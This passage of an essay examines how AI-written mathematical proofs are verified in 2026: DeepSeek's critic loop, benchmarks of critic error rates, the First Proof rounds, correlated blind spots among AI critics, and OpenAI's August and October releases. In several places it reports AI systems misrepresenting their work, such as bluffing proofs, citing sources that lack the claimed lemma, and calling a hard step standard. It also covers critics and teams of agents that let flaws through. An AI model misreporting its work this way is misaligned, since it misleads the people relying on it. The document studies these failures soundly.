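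| Critic's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | at most 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator that can't find a proof therefore does better to admit it than to bluff.

As the generator improved, its mistakes became subtler and the experts needed longer to grade its proofs. Shao and colleagues automated the grading by having the critic write many reports on each proof and the second critic check every report of a fault several times. A proof got the lowest score in its reports if these checks confirmed enough of the reports giving that score, and it got 1 if they confirmed no objection. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human graders entirely.

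In spot checks, the automatic grades agreed well with expert opinion. But the procedure can reinforce the critic's errors. If the critic never detects a certain kind of flaw, proofs with that flaw get a grade of 1, and the next version of the critic is trained on those grades to treat such proofs as correct.

For the hardest problems, the finished model writes 64 proofs and 64 reports on each. It keeps the 64 proofs with the best average scores and pairs each with eight reports, preferably ones that found faults. It then writes a revised proof from each of these 512 pairs. It repeats this until a proof passes all 64 checks, up to 16 times.

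Human experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. The proofs of all fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and in the failed attempts the model could usually identify what was wrong. So on contest problems, whose proofs fill a few pages, a proof that passed this many checks was normally correct.

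### How the loop differs from a debate

In a debate, Bob is rewarded whenever Alice loses. DeepSeek's critic is rewarded for matching the correct grade, whether that grade is good or bad for the generator. It therefore has an incentive to pass a correct proof, which Bob lacked in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, so its failure to object is stronger evidence than Bob's that a proof is correct. But someone has to know the correct grades, at least at the start, and debate is meant to supervise systems on questions where nobody knows them.

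The second critic resembles the judge in cross-examination because it rules on a particular objection instead of searching the whole proof. Shao and colleagues found that models learn to judge objections more easily than they learn to find faults. The second critic acts only when the first raises an objection, so it protects sound proofs from false alarms but doesn't catch flaws the first one misses.

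The generator may also revise its proof in response to objections, whereas in cross-examination the text is fixed and one bad step loses the game. Revision produces better proofs, but no theorem bounds the probability that the final version is wrong. The only way to measure such a critic's reliability is to test it on proofs already known to be correct or incorrect.

### How often critics are wrong

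Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, ran a large test of this kind. They collected 888 AI-written proofs of problems from university examinations, doctoral qualifying examinations, textbooks and a student contest. Experts with PhD-level training read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from slips that an author could easily repair. Eleven models then judged the proofs without seeing the experts' verdicts. The results for five of them were:

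| Critic | Flawed proofs it accepted | Sound proofs it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 26.7% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.0% | 33.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% |

At these rates, the share of accepted proofs that are wrong depends on how many proofs are flawed to begin with. If half are flawed, about 25 per cent of the proofs that GPT-5.5 accepts are wrong, compared with 3.6 per cent if a tenth are flawed.

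The rates probably understate how well AI critics would do on an ordinary batch of proofs today, because Kong and colleagues chose to keep proofs on which a smaller AI critic had given inconsistent verdicts, and the models date from before autumn 2026. On the other hand, examination problems are easier than research problems. Among 91 proofs at qualifying-exam level, GPT-5.5 accepted only 53 per cent of the sound ones.

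GPT-5.5 rejected 95 sound proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example by treating a conventional omission or an unusual notation as a real error. Most of the flaws it missed were unjustified leaps and incomplete arguments, which a reader can often recognise only by keeping the whole proof in mind. It often failed to notice when another model had left a proof incomplete, although it rarely did so in its own proofs.

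A critic may also reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason. When credit also depended on how well the critic identified and explained the actual error, GPT-5.5's score on flawed proofs fell from 73.3 to 55.1 per cent. In a loop of criticism and revision, the reviser will repair whatever the critic complained about and may leave the actual error in place.

Developers can make a critic stricter, but it then rejects more sound proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found instructions that let small models detect the vast majority of reasoning errors. The same instructions made them reject up to 37.3 per cent of correct proofs, so the researchers had to search for a second set that balanced detecting errors with accepting correct proofs.

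Tests on research mathematics are smaller. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a critic on 21 proofs. The critic examines one step at a time and then confirms each suspected flaw. It caught all ten invalid proofs and accepted eight of the eleven valid ones. Three simpler critics repeatedly accepted some of the invalid proofs. Ten invalid proofs are too few to show that the critic rarely misses one, since a critic that misses 20 per cent of invalid proofs on average would still catch all ten about one time in nine.

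One of its three false alarms was arguably correct. The proof divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix that the problem described only as positive semi-definite, and such a matrix can have zeros on its diagonal. The human expert had assumed, without saying so, that the entries were positive, as they usually are in practice. An author could answer this objection with half a sentence.

In *TCS-BENCH*, Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues (2026) report that a critic of proofs in theoretical computer science was over 90 per cent accurate on 100 AI-written proofs, of which experts had judged 50 correct and 50 incorrect. The critic collected four verdicts from Gemini 3.1 Flash, a cheap model, and accepted a proof if at least three were favourable. It could also read the published proof of the same theorem, a great advantage that no critic of a new theorem has. The developers automatically tuned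 its instructions to agree with the experts, so it may do less well on unfamiliar proofs.

The most realistic test uses mistakes that mathematicians published. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests critics on research papers whose authors later corrected an error. The critics must find the error in the earlier version, and their answers are checked against the authors' correction notes. The paper's method, as Yang and colleagues summarise it, rewrites a proof into modules with stated premises and a conclusion, so that a critic can check each one separately. This method found more of the known errors than competing methods, with fewer false alarms, but the task remained very hard. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real errors that the authors never noticed.

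### First Proof

In First Proof, mathematicians test AI systems on questions from their own unpublished research. It shows which errors specialists find after AI systems have done their checking, though it doesn't score critics directly.

In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions for the first round of *First Proof* and kept the answers encrypted until 13 February. OpenAI posted attempts at all ten on 14 February. On 20 February it wrote that at least five, for problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, had a high chance of being correct. It had at first also believed its proof for problem 2 was correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

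OpenAI had set up exchanges between its model and ChatGPT, partly to verify the proofs, and for some problems its staff had chosen the best of several attempts. The proof for problem 2 passed this process as a whole, and its error was found only when outside specialists examined it. OpenAI described the effort as a fast sprint, and a slower process might have caught the error.

According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers found some of the submitted solutions nearly impossible to vet. For the second round, they ran all the systems themselves and recruited 30 specialists as referees. Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it.

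Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues published the verdicts in June 2026 in *First Proof Second Batch*. Three of the four systems were *harnesses*, programs that call existing models many times to write, check and combine proofs. The fourth was GPT-5.5 Pro, queried once per problem. In the table, a solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

| System | Main model | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
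|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| Single query | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Princeton Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

A technical failure kept ProofCouncil from answering one problem, and other failures disrupted Momus. Altogether, 17 of the 39 solutions passed. The UCLA harness cost 41 times as much as the single query and produced passing solutions to the same number of problems, though the quality of those solutions sometimes differed.

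The referees repeatedly found that AI systems wrote out the routine parts in detail but rushed the hardest step. The systems sometimes called that step a standard argument or cited a paper that did not contain the claimed result. One solution quoted a theorem that was essentially the problem itself and attributed it to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem. A reader could confirm that the theorem wasn't there by opening the paper.

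Another error was much harder to find. A solution about random processes needed a property to hold for every starting point, but the theorem it cited guarantees the property only for *almost* every starting point, which allows exceptions on a negligible set. In the solution, this property was described as the key point and the proof as complete. The organisers remarked that a non-specialist would have trouble isolating the mistake.

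By October the systems had improved. First Proof (2026) reports that in the third round ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems for $1,888, while GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. Wrong answers now lost points, to discourage systems from answering without a proof. Criticism and extra computing power could not make up for a weak model. A harness built on Kimi K3, a model with downloadable weights, cost about $2,000 to run, and all its solutions contained major errors.

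Specialists' scrutiny also mattered outside the benchmark. By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 within four days of its mass release in October.

### What three critics can miss together

Using several critics can catch flaws that a single critic misses, but it helps less when the critics tend to miss the same flaws.

Suppose each critic misses 20 per cent of flaws and the misses are independent. The chance that three critics all miss a given flaw is then

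0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008,

or 0.8 per cent.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of flaws escape every critic, while each critic still misses 20 per cent overall. If *m* is a critic's miss rate for the other 95 per cent of flaws, then

0.05 + 0.95*m* = 0.20,

so *m* = 0.15/0.95, or about 0.158. If the critics are independent on those other flaws, the share that all three miss is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158³ ≈ 0.054,

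or 5.4 per cent. This is nearly seven times as high as before. A fourth critic would lower it only to about 5.1 per cent, and no number of critics could bring it below 5.

A developer who tests the critics one at a time can't tell these two situations apart, because each critic misses 20 per cent of the flawed proofs in both. The developer has to give all the critics the same flawed proofs and count the ones that all of them miss.

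Kong and colleagues did something similar by repeatedly running a single critic that they had trained on expert verdicts. One run missed 23 per cent of the flawed proofs in a test set. When they ran the critic eight times and accepted a proof only if all eight runs did, they still missed 15 per cent. If the runs had been independent, they would have missed only about eight flawed proofs in a million (0.23⁸).

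Under the equation above, the figures fit a critic that never detects the flaw in about 15 per cent of flawed proofs and misses it in about 9 per cent of the others on any one run. The true pattern is surely less clear-cut, and the test set had only 94 proofs. But most of this critic's misses seem to have been blind spots, which running it again does not fix.

The same dependence between runs keeps the rule from rejecting most sound proofs. A single run accepted 81.4 per cent of them. If the runs had been independent, all eight would have accepted a sound proof only 19 per cent of the time, which would make the rule useless. In fact, all eight did so 79.4 per cent of the time. Independent critics would catch more flaws, but a rule that rejects a proof after one objection would then also reject many more correct proofs, unless the objections are themselves checked, as the second critic in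 DeepSeekMath-V2 does.

### Whether a different model helps

A model seems to be an especially poor critic of its own proofs. Paparas and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro criticise its own work repeatedly. The critiques were unanimous in 93.4 per cent of the cases in which it accepted its own proof, so further critiques from the same model added almost nothing.

Critiques by another model were much more informative. When one proof was correct and the other incorrect, the correct one received the more favourable critiques about 85 to 90 per cent of the time. Paparas and colleagues used these critiques to choose between proofs by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They had the second model criticise the first model's proof eight times, and submitted the second model's proof instead if at most half of the critiques were favourable.

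Alone, the two models solved 162 and 165 of 300 problems, and 217 were solved by at least one of them. Together with this rule they solved 213, so the rule nearly always picked a correct proof when there was one. An AI grader with access to the published proofs decided which proofs were correct. Both models come from Google, so the result shows that a different model can help even if it comes from the same developer.

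Systems that use the same model can make the same mistake. One problem in the second round of First Proof involved several coins, each with probability *p* of landing heads, whose weights add up to 1. The task was to find every *p* for which, whatever the weights, the heads have a total weight of at least *p* with probability at least *p*. The UCLA harness and the single query, both based on GPT-5.5 Pro, relied on essentially the same two lemmas. Both cited sources for the lemmas, but Abouzaid and colleagues report that those sources did not contain them. The referees also found a counterexample to one of the lemmas as the harness had stated it. The harness run cost $637 and the single query $16, so using the same model much more had not removed the error.

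ProofCouncil avoided those lemmas, and its solution to that problem passed with a partly new argument. It also relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro but made some use of models from Google and Anthropic. In the third round, according to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), it again combined models from all three developers. Mixing developers may have helped it outperform GPT-6 Astra alone in that round, but ProofCouncil also spent about 50 times as much, and nobody ran the same harness with only OpenAI models.

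Yang and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the critic. They had GPT-5.5 write proofs under four workflows and judge them, then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the same proofs. With the change of judge, the number of theorems with an accepted proof fell from 84 to 72 for the simple loop of criticism and revision, but rose slightly, from 101 to 103, for the most elaborate workflow. The fall may have occurred because the generator learned within the loop what a GPT-5.5 critic lets pass, but the rise in the other workflow weakens that explanation, and no expert checked which judge was right where they disagreed. Opus 4.8 was also the most lenient of the five critics in Kong and colleagues' table, so another developer's model is not automatically a better check.

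The evidence therefore supports using a different model as critic, and Carro and colleagues' finding that mixed panels of AI judges corrected each other better also supports this. The evidence does not yet show how much more it helps to use a model from a different developer. Models from different companies are trained on many of the same textbooks and papers, so a false lemma often repeated in the literature could mislead all of them.

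### Critics that leave the checking to each other

The calculation for three critics also assumes that each works as hard in a group as it would alone. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srivinasan and colleagues tested this assumption for AI agents on software and consulting tasks. Agents in teams checked less than single agents and more often ignored or deflected problems. The researchers attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to someone else.

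Even a modest effect of this kind would let many more flaws through proof checking. If each of three critics misses 40 per cent of flaws instead of 20 because it relies on the other two, the share that all three miss rises eightfold, from 0.8 per cent (0.2³) to 6.4 per cent (0.4³), even if their misses are independent.

Developers can reduce this risk by running the critics separately, as DeepSeek does for its 64 reports, so that no critic can rely on another's report.

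## How AI proofs were checked before publication in 2026

Shao and colleagues could measure how reliable their critics were because experts had graded many of the proofs. A company that publishes the first proof of an open problem has no such grades. How well its checks worked becomes clear only later, when other people find errors or build on the result. Two OpenAI releases, from August and October, are useful to compare because only the August one came with a formal proof of every result.

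### August: ten results with Lean certificates

On 1 August OpenAI announced ten results on long-standing open problems. OpenAI says an internal version of its Astra model found the arguments, using tokens that would cost about $2,000 at the rates for its Sol model. People then turned the arguments into manuscripts with the model's help. Finally, for each result the model wrote a Lean certificate, which is a formal proof that anyone can check.

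Lean checks only this code, so a mistake in a manuscript might be absent from the certificate and does not necessarily indicate a problem with the theorem.

According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the ten main files contain no `sorry` and declare no axioms of their own. They also avoid `native_decide`, a command that hands part of a proof to Lean's compiler and so requires readers to trust the compiler as well as the kernel. Elsewhere in the repository, `sorry` appears only in the challenge files for Comparator, where it is expected.

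The repository also carried the label "agent-reviewed", which means that an AI agent looked over the material but doesn't indicate how often that agent misses errors. The kernel had already checked the steps, so the reviewer's main job was to compare the formal statements with the manuscripts, and AI judges still make mistakes at that.

### An audit that had to correct itself

*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) summarises what reviewers had found in the ten manuscripts by late August. It covers 18 reports, some written with AI assistance, and no confirmed error in a main result remained. Sienicki and Sienicki organised the review project and wrote part of it, so their summary is not independent of the reports.

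The reports also differ in depth. A reviewer of the sphere-packing chapter recalculated a central constant and got the same value, about 0.6044, but did not rederive all the estimates behind it. Three of the ten chapters had only one report each.

The most serious accusation turned out to be the auditors' own mistake. It concerned the chapter on quantum games, in which two players play *n* rounds at once and the theorem limits their chance of winning them all. Let *D* be a set of rounds, *W*ᵢ the event that the players win round *i*, and *W*_D the event that they win every round in *D*. The proof uses the condition

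(1/(*n* − |*D*|)) × Σ_{*i* ∉ *D*} P(not *W*ᵢ | *W*_D) > δ

If the players have won every round in *D*, their average chance of losing one of the other rounds is more than δ, so at least one of those rounds has a chance of loss above δ. Adding that round to *D* multiplies the chance of winning every round in *D* by less than 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1, twenty such additions reduce the chance to below 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent.

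The manuscript writes "not" as a bar over *W*ᵢ. A program that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, which turned the condition into one about the average chance of *winning*. Players who win every round with certainty satisfy that condition, and their chances never shrink, so the altered argument is wrong. The auditors reported that the condition was reversed, then withdrew the claim after checking the typeset page.

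Cross-examination would have handled this accusation well, because the judge reads the disputed line in the prover's own text. An AI critic working from extracted text can make the same mistake as the auditors, and so can a judge who reads only the critic's quotation of a formula.

In the chapter on Ehrhart's volume conjecture, a specialist could not fully verify the written proof, although Lean had accepted a complete formal one. The conjecture concerns the largest possible volume of a convex body whose centre of mass is the only lattice point inside it. Neither reviewer found an error, but one asked for minor revisions and the other for major ones because several steps were too compressed to check.

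Sienicki and Sienicki also report that OpenAI's repository specified Lean 4.32.0, which predates the fix for July's soundness bug. Anyone who relies on the ten proofs should recheck them with a current kernel, although the use of an older version is not evidence against them.

### Support from later research

A later theorem can confirm a result without anyone checking the original proof. One of the ten results concerns the closest vector problem, which is to find the lattice point nearest to a given point. OpenAI's theorem is that in *n* dimensions it is hard even to find a lattice point whose distance is within a factor of *n*^(1/400) of the shortest. Song, a researcher outside the project, has since proved the same for larger factors, close to *n*^(1/8).

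In a million dimensions, these factors are about 1.04 and 5.6. A method that got within a factor of 1.04 would also get within 5.6, so if getting within 5.6 is hard, getting within 1.04 must be too. If Song's proof is right and uses the same definitions and assumptions, OpenAI's theorem is true even if OpenAI's proof contains a mistake.

The disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture is less fully supported. Another mathematician, Zhou, worked independently of OpenAI's project and found a pair of groups that refutes the conjecture. One pair doesn't prove OpenAI's theorem that there is an infinite family of such groups. Zhou also used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the second proof isn't fully independent.

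eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that, according to Alpöge, Anthropic's Claude Fable reproduced about half of the ten results within 24 hours, without internet access or human guidance. This seems to be the closest that the two companies' systems came to checking each other's proofs, and it happened after publication. No laboratory appears to have asked a competitor's system to examine a proof before release.

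Many of the complaints in August were about credit. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes mathematicians who were unhappy with how OpenAI handled the release. Some researchers suspected that key ideas came from their own unpublished work. A Lean certificate can't settle that question, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who had the idea.

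### October: 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, and that each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing time on average. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems.

OpenAI warned readers that some results without a formal version "could have issues", according to the repository notice quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the papers on computer science and related fields. The company promised to fix errors quickly and to keep every earlier version public.

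Published counts of results with formal proofs differ slightly. Leech and colleagues report that 42 per cent had a complete Lean certificate. Buzzard counted 290 papers with Lean code among the 722, or 40 per cent. Liu writes in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) that about half of the results had no verification at release.

The first two figures are consistent if Leech and colleagues counted families. A family contains about two papers on average, and 42 per cent of 372 is about 156 families, which could account for 290 papers. Liu's figure is rougher and may include partly formalised results among the verified ones.

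All three figures overstate how many papers have had their main theorem checked. The code for around 38 of the 290 papers does not state the main theorem, which leaves about 252 papers, or 35 per cent of the total. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes Scientific American as calling the results with Lean proofs "all but certain to be correct". That is fair for the theorems in the code, but when Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had yet confirmed that those theorems matched the ones in the papers.

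### One sign error, three papers

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October because of a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

The three papers almost certainly had no complete Lean proofs of their main theorems. If they had, OpenAI could have kept the theorems and repaired only the written arguments. Lean's kernel would also have rejected any formal proof that relied on the wrong sign.

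Errors in a large release are harder to contain when its papers depend on one another. The release includes a 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers, the question of whether an algorithm can decide if a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new papers in the release. If each of the three papers independently had a 5 per cent chance of containing a fatal error, the chance that the whole argument holds would be 0.95³, or about 86 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for each paper alone.

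The evidence for the paper on the Riemann zeta function is much stronger. The paper proves in 199 pages that the function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, and Leech and colleagues link to a repeat of the Lean check by someone outside OpenAI. Six weeks later, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis also confirmed the result by showing that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2.

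OpenAI also repaired 14 proofs within four days. Together with the withdrawals, that makes 17 corrections for 722 papers, or about 2 per cent. This includes only the errors people had found and reported by then.

### What an outside critic found

Liu's account suggests that the true number of papers with errors was much higher. It also describes OSVerify, an AI critic that Liu helped develop. One agent splits a proof into parts and flags possible errors. A second agent examines each one separately and classifies it as unfounded, minor or substantial.

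OSVerify, running on GPT-6 Astra, checked eleven of OpenAI's October papers and found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the papers' main conclusions still held after revision. OpenAI's internal review had missed all of these mistakes. Little is known about that review, except that it was apparently done by the same model that wrote the papers. Its failure is consistent with the finding by Paparas and colleagues that a model's repeated criticism of its own proofs adds very little.

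The eleven papers were not a random sample. Each claimed progress on a central problem, such as the Kakeya conjecture in four dimensions, and papers like these are probably harder to get right than most. If the sample had been random, we could be 95 per cent confident that at least three quarters of all the papers contained such mistakes. Even allowing for the selection, finding them in all eleven papers is hard to reconcile with the idea that 17 corrections had dealt with most of the errors.

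OSVerify has also found errors before publication. Liu and two other mathematicians had an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a question about elliptic curves that had been open for more than 55 years. They ran twelve separate checks of an early draft, using Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra, and found no errors. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found an error and suggested repairs for the three places it affected.

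If the twelve checks had been independent and each had a 50% chance of catching the error, the chance of all twelve missing it would have been 1 in 4,096. So the checks probably shared a weakness, although the models came from two different companies. Organising the search differently helped, even with an older model.

In a second manuscript, on a conjecture about two ways of constructing bases in algebra, OSVerify caught a major error that Codex had missed. After GPT-6 Pro fixed it, ChatGPT and Codex checked the new version three more times and reported no errors. OSVerify then found a second error, which again invalidated the argument.

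These success stories come from one of OSVerify's developers and include no count of false alarms on research papers. OSVerify also misses many invalid proofs. In a test on solutions to First Proof problems, running on a fairly weak model and allowed to reject at most 5 per cent of the valid solutions, it caught 58 per cent of the invalid ones, compared with 36 per cent for a vote among 16 verdicts by the same model.

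### When checking can wait

Some proofs need little checking before release because outsiders can check them quickly afterwards. In August, Alpöge and two colleagues, working with Claude, announced a Hadamard matrix of order 668, the smallest size for which none had been known. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. A simple program can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows, so nobody has to know how Claude found the table or trust the people who published it.

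The other major results of the year varied in what their authors published and in who checked it:

| Result | What its authors published | Checks by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture (OpenAI, May) | A written proof | OpenAI privately asked several mathematicians to verify it. Nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument. |
| Disproof of the Jacobian conjecture (Alpöge with Claude, July) | An explicit counterexample | The proof assistant Isabelle confirmed it within a day. |
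| A complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere (Alpöge with Claude, August) | A 108-page manuscript | One mathematician wrote a self-contained explanation, and another formalised the proof in Lean. |
| Blowup in the Navier–Stokes equations with an outside force (OpenAI, September) | A proof with about 230,000 lines of Lean | Some critics disputed whether the formal statement matched the informal one. |
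| The Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude, November) | 17 million lines of Lean and a short note | The Lean and Mathlib communities vouched for it a day later. |

The May result is the clearest case of human review at a company's request. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* names Daniel Litt, Will Sawin and Timothy Gowers among the mathematicians OpenAI contacted, and Sawin later improved the construction. Days after the announcement, Anthropic reported that its own model had found a slightly weaker disproof.

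This kind of review is too slow for the October release. If one specialist needed ten working days for each of the 432 papers without Lean code, reading them all once would take about 20 years of full-time work. Outsiders can't check long written proofs quickly either, so companies are left with AI critics or formalisation for these proofs.

### What mathematicians asked the companies to do

A week before the October release, an advisory group of mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). OpenAI had helped to assemble the group. Its recommendations drew on more than 600 replies to a survey about one case, in which OpenAI had announced that it had many results but gave no details. A "clear plurality" of respondents supported the recommendations, meaning more than supported any alternative but possibly less than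 half.

Mathematicians normally expect a paper's authors to understand the argument, verify it themselves and take responsibility for it. The group wants this to remain the rule whenever someone understands the proof, and thinks that person should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks about it.

For proofs that nobody understands yet, the group set out what a company should publish and do. The October release followed some of these recommendations:

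| Recommendation | October release |
|---|---|
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Lean code for 290 of 722 papers |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for every result | Both for only ten results |
| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | About 4,000 problems attempted, with results in 372 families |
| Deposit the papers in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own repository on GitHub |
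| Stop testing advanced mathematical problems on private models | OpenAI refused |

TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI refused because it considers it important to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics and science to develop tools for those fields faster.

The number of failed attempts helps readers judge a release. Suppose a model is asked 4,000 questions, truly solves 300, and produces a wrong but convincing proof for 2 per cent of the other 3,700. Then 74 of its 374 convincing proofs are wrong, or about one in five. If it had been asked only 400 questions and had solved the same 300, the same error rate would produce two wrong proofs. Critics might catch most of the 74, but the number they have to catch depends on how many hard problems the company tried.

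The group relies mainly on formalisation to check that a newly released proof is correct. If formalising a paper would take unacceptably long, the company should state exactly how much of the proof Lean has checked, for example everything except some standard results. The group does not ask for an outside referee or a separate AI critic before release. Given how many errors OSVerify found, a requirement to run an independent critic on every unformalised paper would have been useful and easy to meet. Liu estimates that checking one paper takes one to five hours and less than a tenth of a subscriber's weekly allowance.

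### Correct, but not understood

Many mathematicians think it is not enough for a proof to be correct. More than two dozen Fields Medal winners signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems threatens the purpose of mathematical research. People who object to releasing unread proofs usually argue both that a proof nobody has read may be wrong and that it has little value even if it is right.

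The October release strongly supports the first claim for papers without formal proofs. The claim is much weaker for a complete Lean proof of a faithful statement. Having people read such a proof would add little confidence in its steps, because they overlook errors that Lean's kernel rejects. They can also see errors that aren't there, as the August auditors did.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, accepts that Lean is reliable and admits to believing theorems it has verified. But in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he calls this belief an appeal to authority. On this view, mathematicians know that a theorem is true only once they have studied the proof and convinced themselves.

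A good reply is that mathematicians routinely trust authorities when they cite theorems whose proofs they have never read, on the word of an anonymous referee. Lean is a better authority than the referee because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat its check, using kernels written by different programmers. If Friedman's standard for knowledge is right, most mathematicians don't know most of the theorems they use, and this was true long before AI.

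But Friedman also describes what people gain from doubting a proof. In an example from the mathematician David Bessis, someone tests the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points by trying to imagine a line that meets it in three. They will fail, but they will see more clearly why it can't be done. Friedman cites the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who sees deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic. Friedman's teachers played the sceptic even when they didn't doubt the claims, because a student learns by having to answer.

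The kernel of a proof assistant catches errors in place of a human sceptic, but its checks don't help people understand the proof. An AI critic might help a little, since its objections and the prover's answers leave a record in ordinary language that people can study.

In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which they read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use it in other work. They were writing about proofs that computer programs are correct, which they thought would be too long and tedious for anyone to read or discuss.

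Events after August suggest that AI proofs need not share this fate. Within weeks, Francesco Fournier-Facio had produced different examples using the same criterion as OpenAI's construction of a non-sofic group. Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom examined how the construction works and derived new groups from it. They had a written argument with ideas they could use. The Riemann proof came as code with a short note, which gives readers much less to work with.

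A theorem can be useful before anyone understands its proof. For example, mathematicians no longer need to spend years trying to prove Connes's conjecture. Understanding can also come later, so the claim that unread proofs have little value seems too strong. The advisory group wants the companies to help pay for the work of understanding proofs, while leaving mathematicians to decide how to pursue it. Liu ranks people who understand a solution and explain it to others above those who found it with AI tools, and far above those who built the tools.

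A harder objection to answer is that mathematicians develop their understanding by working on unsolved problems. Friedman recalls describing a research problem to a famous mathematician, who saw within one conversation which assumptions it needed, after Friedman and a supervisor had taken months to work them out. Friedman attributes the difference to years of forming mental pictures and testing them. If AI systems solve most of the problems people would have used to build that skill, explaining the finished proofs may not replace that practice.
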